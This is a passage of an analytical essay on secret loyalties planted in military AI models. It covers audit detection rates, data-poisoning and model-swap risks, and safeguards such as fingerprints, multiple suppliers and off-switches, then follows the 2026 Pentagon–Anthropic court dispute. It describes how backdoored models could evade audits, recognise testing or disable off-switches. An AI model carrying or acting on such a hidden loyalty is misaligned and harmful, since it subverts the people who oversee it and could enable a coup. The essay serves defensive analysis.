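The third advantage Banerjee describes is that the list of likely principals is short. It would include about 25 high-priority people, made up of senior officials at home, in allied countries and in hostile states, and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider would bring the list to between 500 and 2,000 people.

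In Lamerton and Roger's tests, about 5% of responses revealed the loyalty once auditors knew the principal. If each response had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, 59 questions would give a 95% chance of at least one detection, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing 25 possible principals would then take about 1,500 questions, which is easily manageable. The loyalty was harder to detect in models trained on diluted data, with one detection in 150 responses for two of them and none for the third. At a rate of one in 150, auditors would need about 450 questions per name, or some 11,000 in all, which is still manageable.

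False alarms could make a planted loyalty hard to identify. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors the full description and swapped in other politicians' names, the 7-billion-parameter model appeared loyal to its real principal in 18% of responses and to four other politicians in 4% to 8%. An auditor would therefore have to compare rates across names rather than treat one apparently loyal response as proof. Lamerton and Roger think that searching every combination of principal and activating condition would cost too much for even a moderately broad list. But testing 25 names and 100 conditions, with 20 automated conversations for each pair, would take 50,000 conversations, which a defence ministry could surely afford before buying an army of robots. It would be harder for the ministry to know whether its list of conditions included the right one.

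Testing also depends on who chooses the names to test for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US executive branch has every reason to test for loyalty to a supplier or a foreign state, but no such reason to test for loyalty to itself. An official tester could be least willing to try the names that matter most for a coup.

Banerjee notes that defenders may need to catch each attacker only once. An employee caught planting a loyalty can lose his job, go to prison and never work at a leading AI company again, whereas fixing one accidental flaw does not prevent the next. Banerjee concedes that this works less well against foreign states, which are hard to prosecute or to keep out of a network. The argument also holds only if investigators can trace the loyalty to whoever planted it. A defence minister would benefit from a model loyal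 to him, but a rival might have planted the loyalty to ruin him. If the culprit is the chief executive, somebody else must have the power to remove him.

### Loyalties that nobody has built

All this evidence comes from behaviours much narrower than the non-password loyalty that Davidson describes in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. No published experiment has produced such a loyalty, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists whether current methods could do so as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that existing models lacked the necessary intelligence, awareness of their situation and ability to act independently, though they expected this might change soon.

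A broad loyalty could be easier or harder to find than a narrow one. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty took far more training than a simple password backdoor and worked less reliably, so a broad one might need even more training and leave more evidence. The model would also have many more occasions to reveal it. But a model capable of the strategy a broad loyalty requires might also be good at recognising audits. The 0% detection rates come from models incapable of such strategy, so they are uncertain evidence either way.

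No one has publicly reported planting a loyalty in a fielded weapon and then trying to find it. The models that researchers have audited could answer questions, but the software that steers a drone may have no language at all. Auditors would then have to put it in staged situations and watch what it did. Those tests could miss a planted loyalty, because a desert test range doesn't look much like a parliament building with the army's own vehicles outside. An AI adviser to a general staff is much closer to the models that researchers have audited.

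## Safeguards, and who must be trusted with them

Audits miss too much for an army to rely on them alone, so Forethought proposes further safeguards, some for the AI project that trains the models and some for the armed force that uses them. Most of these safeguards spread control among more people, who then have to be trusted with it.

### Inside the AI project

Forethought proposes splitting the development of a model among separate teams, so that nobody controls every stage, and keeping human teams in charge even after AI systems can do all the work. A rogue engineer would then need accomplices. Several people would also review all the code used in development, which would make it harder to hide an extra round of training. Code review does much less against poisoned data, because data can be poisoned without changing any code. If the reviewers rely on the project's own AI systems to read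 the code, a hidden loyalty in those systems could defeat the review.

A model fingerprint protects against tampering after training. The developer runs the model's parameters through a hash function, which produces a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one parameter. Several people store copies of the code securely and regularly check it against the model in use. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since the developer took the fingerprint, but it cannot reveal a loyalty planted earlier.

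Davidson distinguishes three levels of security that a company might reach, which he calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C. An attacker there doesn't need to poison the training data, because he can replace the audited model with a disloyal one that no auditor has seen. This is an ordinary security problem that better auditing can't solve. Under Plan B, the auditors know that the model they examined is the one in use, but they lack a reliable record of its training data. Davidson expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient.

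Plan A lets the company filter out suspicious data before training and gives auditors the rest to study. It could still fail if the poisoned data looked innocent, or if an attacker could keep testing examples against the company's filter until some got through. Davidson suggests addressing the second problem by restricting knowledge of how the filter works. He thinks it more likely than not that companies will have adopted Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could do much of the engineering. He is less hopeful if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Either way, Plan A depends on the company wanting to keep these records, which a chief executive plotting a coup would not want to do.

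Forethought would also train the AI systems that do the research to refuse to plant loyalties or help anyone get around security. But honest researchers also plant loyalties, as Lamerton and Roger did, and a model may be unable to tell the difference. One answer is to allow such work but log it and compare it with each person's official duties. Another is to require approval from several people, and from more people for projects that use a lot of computing power.

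Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, and that it is hard to justify removing a safeguard that barely reduces productivity. This argument is persuasive for an executive who is gradually tempted to seize power, but much less so for one like Reeves, who starts by replacing the people who would object.

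### In the armed forces

Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of an army's autonomous systems. If one supplier's systems have a planted loyalty, the plotter controls 25% of the force, well above the tenth that Davidson thinks could be enough if the rest did nothing. The army would need at least eleven equal suppliers to keep each one's share below a tenth. If all four build on one AI project's models, a loyalty planted in that project could reach the whole force. Forethought therefore wants the army to use models from several AI projects as well as machines from several manufacturers.

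Adding suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is disloyal. If each of the four has an independent 5% chance of supplying systems with a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. But the chance of losing the whole force falls from 5% to 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if the loyal three quarters of the force would resist a coup.

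The calculation also depends on the suppliers' risks being independent. Banerjee expects loyalties to vary across companies, because a single principal is unlikely to plant one in every leading company. A government could then give models from different companies the same task and investigate when their answers differ. That would work better for a planning system, which gives advice every day, than for a robot whose loyalty first shows on the day of the coup. Banerjee also expects several foreign states to have insiders at the leading companies by the time AI can automate AI research, so the assumption of independence is weaker when the principal is a state than when it is a chief executive.

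Rulers have long divided their human forces for similar reasons. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the regular army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But the regular army can resent these forces and attempt a new coup, and rival forces can turn a coup into a civil war. Officers might still resent a rival fleet of robots, even though the robots themselves would not. If the machines were ready to fight one another in the capital, there would also still be a risk of civil war.

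Forethought offers two ways to stop one person from commanding too many machines. In the first, each junior officer controls a small group, and a general can use large numbers only by giving orders through those officers. In the second, large groups act together, but several people must approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and possibly a judicial veto. Both would obstruct a president who expected the robots to obey him alone, but a robot with a backdoor could ignore either safeguard once it received its trigger. The second is also slow, so a military would want an exception for emergencies, which a plotter could exploit by declaring an emergency.

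More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The weapons could still operate abroad, but at home they could be used only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Human soldiers would have to deal with any insurrection, so a plotter would again have to persuade soldiers to fight their countrymen. But he might describe protesters as foreign agents, and robots may be able to seize a parliament by surrounding it, without firing. The ban would also prevent loyal machines from defending the government against rebel soldiers.

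The safeguard aimed most directly at backdoors is a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it works whatever the neural network has learned. It could stop a coup even if every audit had missed the AI's secret loyalty. However, a secretly loyal AI that helped design the receiver or the surrounding software might leave a way to disable the switch. An enemy who stole the codes could also shut down an army in wartime, and a plotter who held them could shut down the machines that were not loyal to him. Having a different person control the switch for each supplier's machines would reduce that danger, but those people would have to act quickly during a coup, when communications might be poor.

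### Refusing unlawful orders

Forethought's most basic rule is that military AI should obey the law and refuse orders to break it. Current systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. A robot that could refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide now.

The rule works best in obvious cases, such as an order to arrest an entire legislature, but plotters usually claim some legal authority. The South Korean troops who went to the National Assembly in 2024 were acting under a declaration of martial law. A robot in their place would have had to judge whether the declaration and its orders were valid before any court had ruled. Forethought adds that leaders might use AI to write justifications designed to persuade such a robot.

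Forethought considers several ways to settle disputed cases and sees a problem with each. If an AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers would have a power nobody could see in the text. If it deferred to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup by issuing absurd rulings that human soldiers would probably ignore. If it relied on its own reading of the law, somebody might exploit a loophole. Asking it to predict what a committee would decide in good faith is more promising but harder to define.

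Forethought's firmest recommendation is to test both the rules and the models on a very wide range of cases, including absurd ones, before deployment. This would expose many mistakes, but the testers would still have to choose the right answer for a crisis in which the president and the legislature each claim the law is on their side. If the models refused to obey either, they would favor whoever already held the important buildings.

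### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who may limit a military's use of AI reached the American courts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

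In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

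Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memo of 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software,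 while Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding.

Michael raised hidden backdoors as a possibility but did not allege that Claude had a particular hidden trigger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the Pentagon's record explaining how a backdoor would work. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and could not access a model after delivery. It said that to change Claude's behaviour it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models.

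It then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements. Its lawyers also told the court that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate (Fortune, 2026).

This later argument is close to Forethought's, and Anthropic's reply only partly answers it. A loyalty planted before delivery could work without a kill switch. The tests Anthropic pointed to compare a model's responses with those of other models and people, so they could miss a well-hidden loyalty, as other black-box audits have. But these problems apply to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Excluding Anthropic therefore does little about hidden loyalties in general, and it leaves the Pentagon with one fewer independent supplier.

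### The rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, set aside one of the two designations. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, after the formal designation, saying of a possible contract that "we are very close here". The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

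On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the person's motive is irrelevant. He accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but noted that it shapes every new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. He warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

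Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" more narrowly, to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. The majority's ruling and Lin's can both formally stand because they apply different definitions of risk, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

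Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing in a petition quoted by Bot Mutiny that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

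### Who sets the limits

A contract that allows any lawful use leaves the armed forces to decide what is lawful at the moment of use. It does not authorise a coup, which is illegal by definition, but a defence secretary plotting one would decide in his own favour. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would apply whatever he claimed about the law. Anthropic's ban was not a strong protection, since the company could neither enforce it nor see a violation. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic designed it to prevent coups.

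A limit trained into the model would be harder for a commander to ignore, but it would also give the military more reason to worry, because the machine might refuse a legitimate order in battle and the supplier might have hidden an exception for itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on related grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights.

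Forethought wants contracts to let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous deployments, and sees it as an advantage that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But the Pentagon didn't need to rewrite Anthropic's terms, because it could exclude the company and look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Henderson warned that the replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If every supplier accepted them, the contracts would hold a commander only to the law as he interpreted it. A united refusal by suppliers would give a few company executives a say in national defence that no voter gave them.

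A legislature could write the limits on domestic use into law and require every supplier to build them into its models. The supplier would publish the rule, and independent testers would look for hidden exceptions. The legislature and the courts would hold a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, so they could tell whether anyone had later changed it. A commander could not then dismiss the limits as a company's veto, and a supplier's chief executive could not lift them alone. But the testers would need access to the model's internals and training records, which a supplier may regard as trade secrets and the military as classified.
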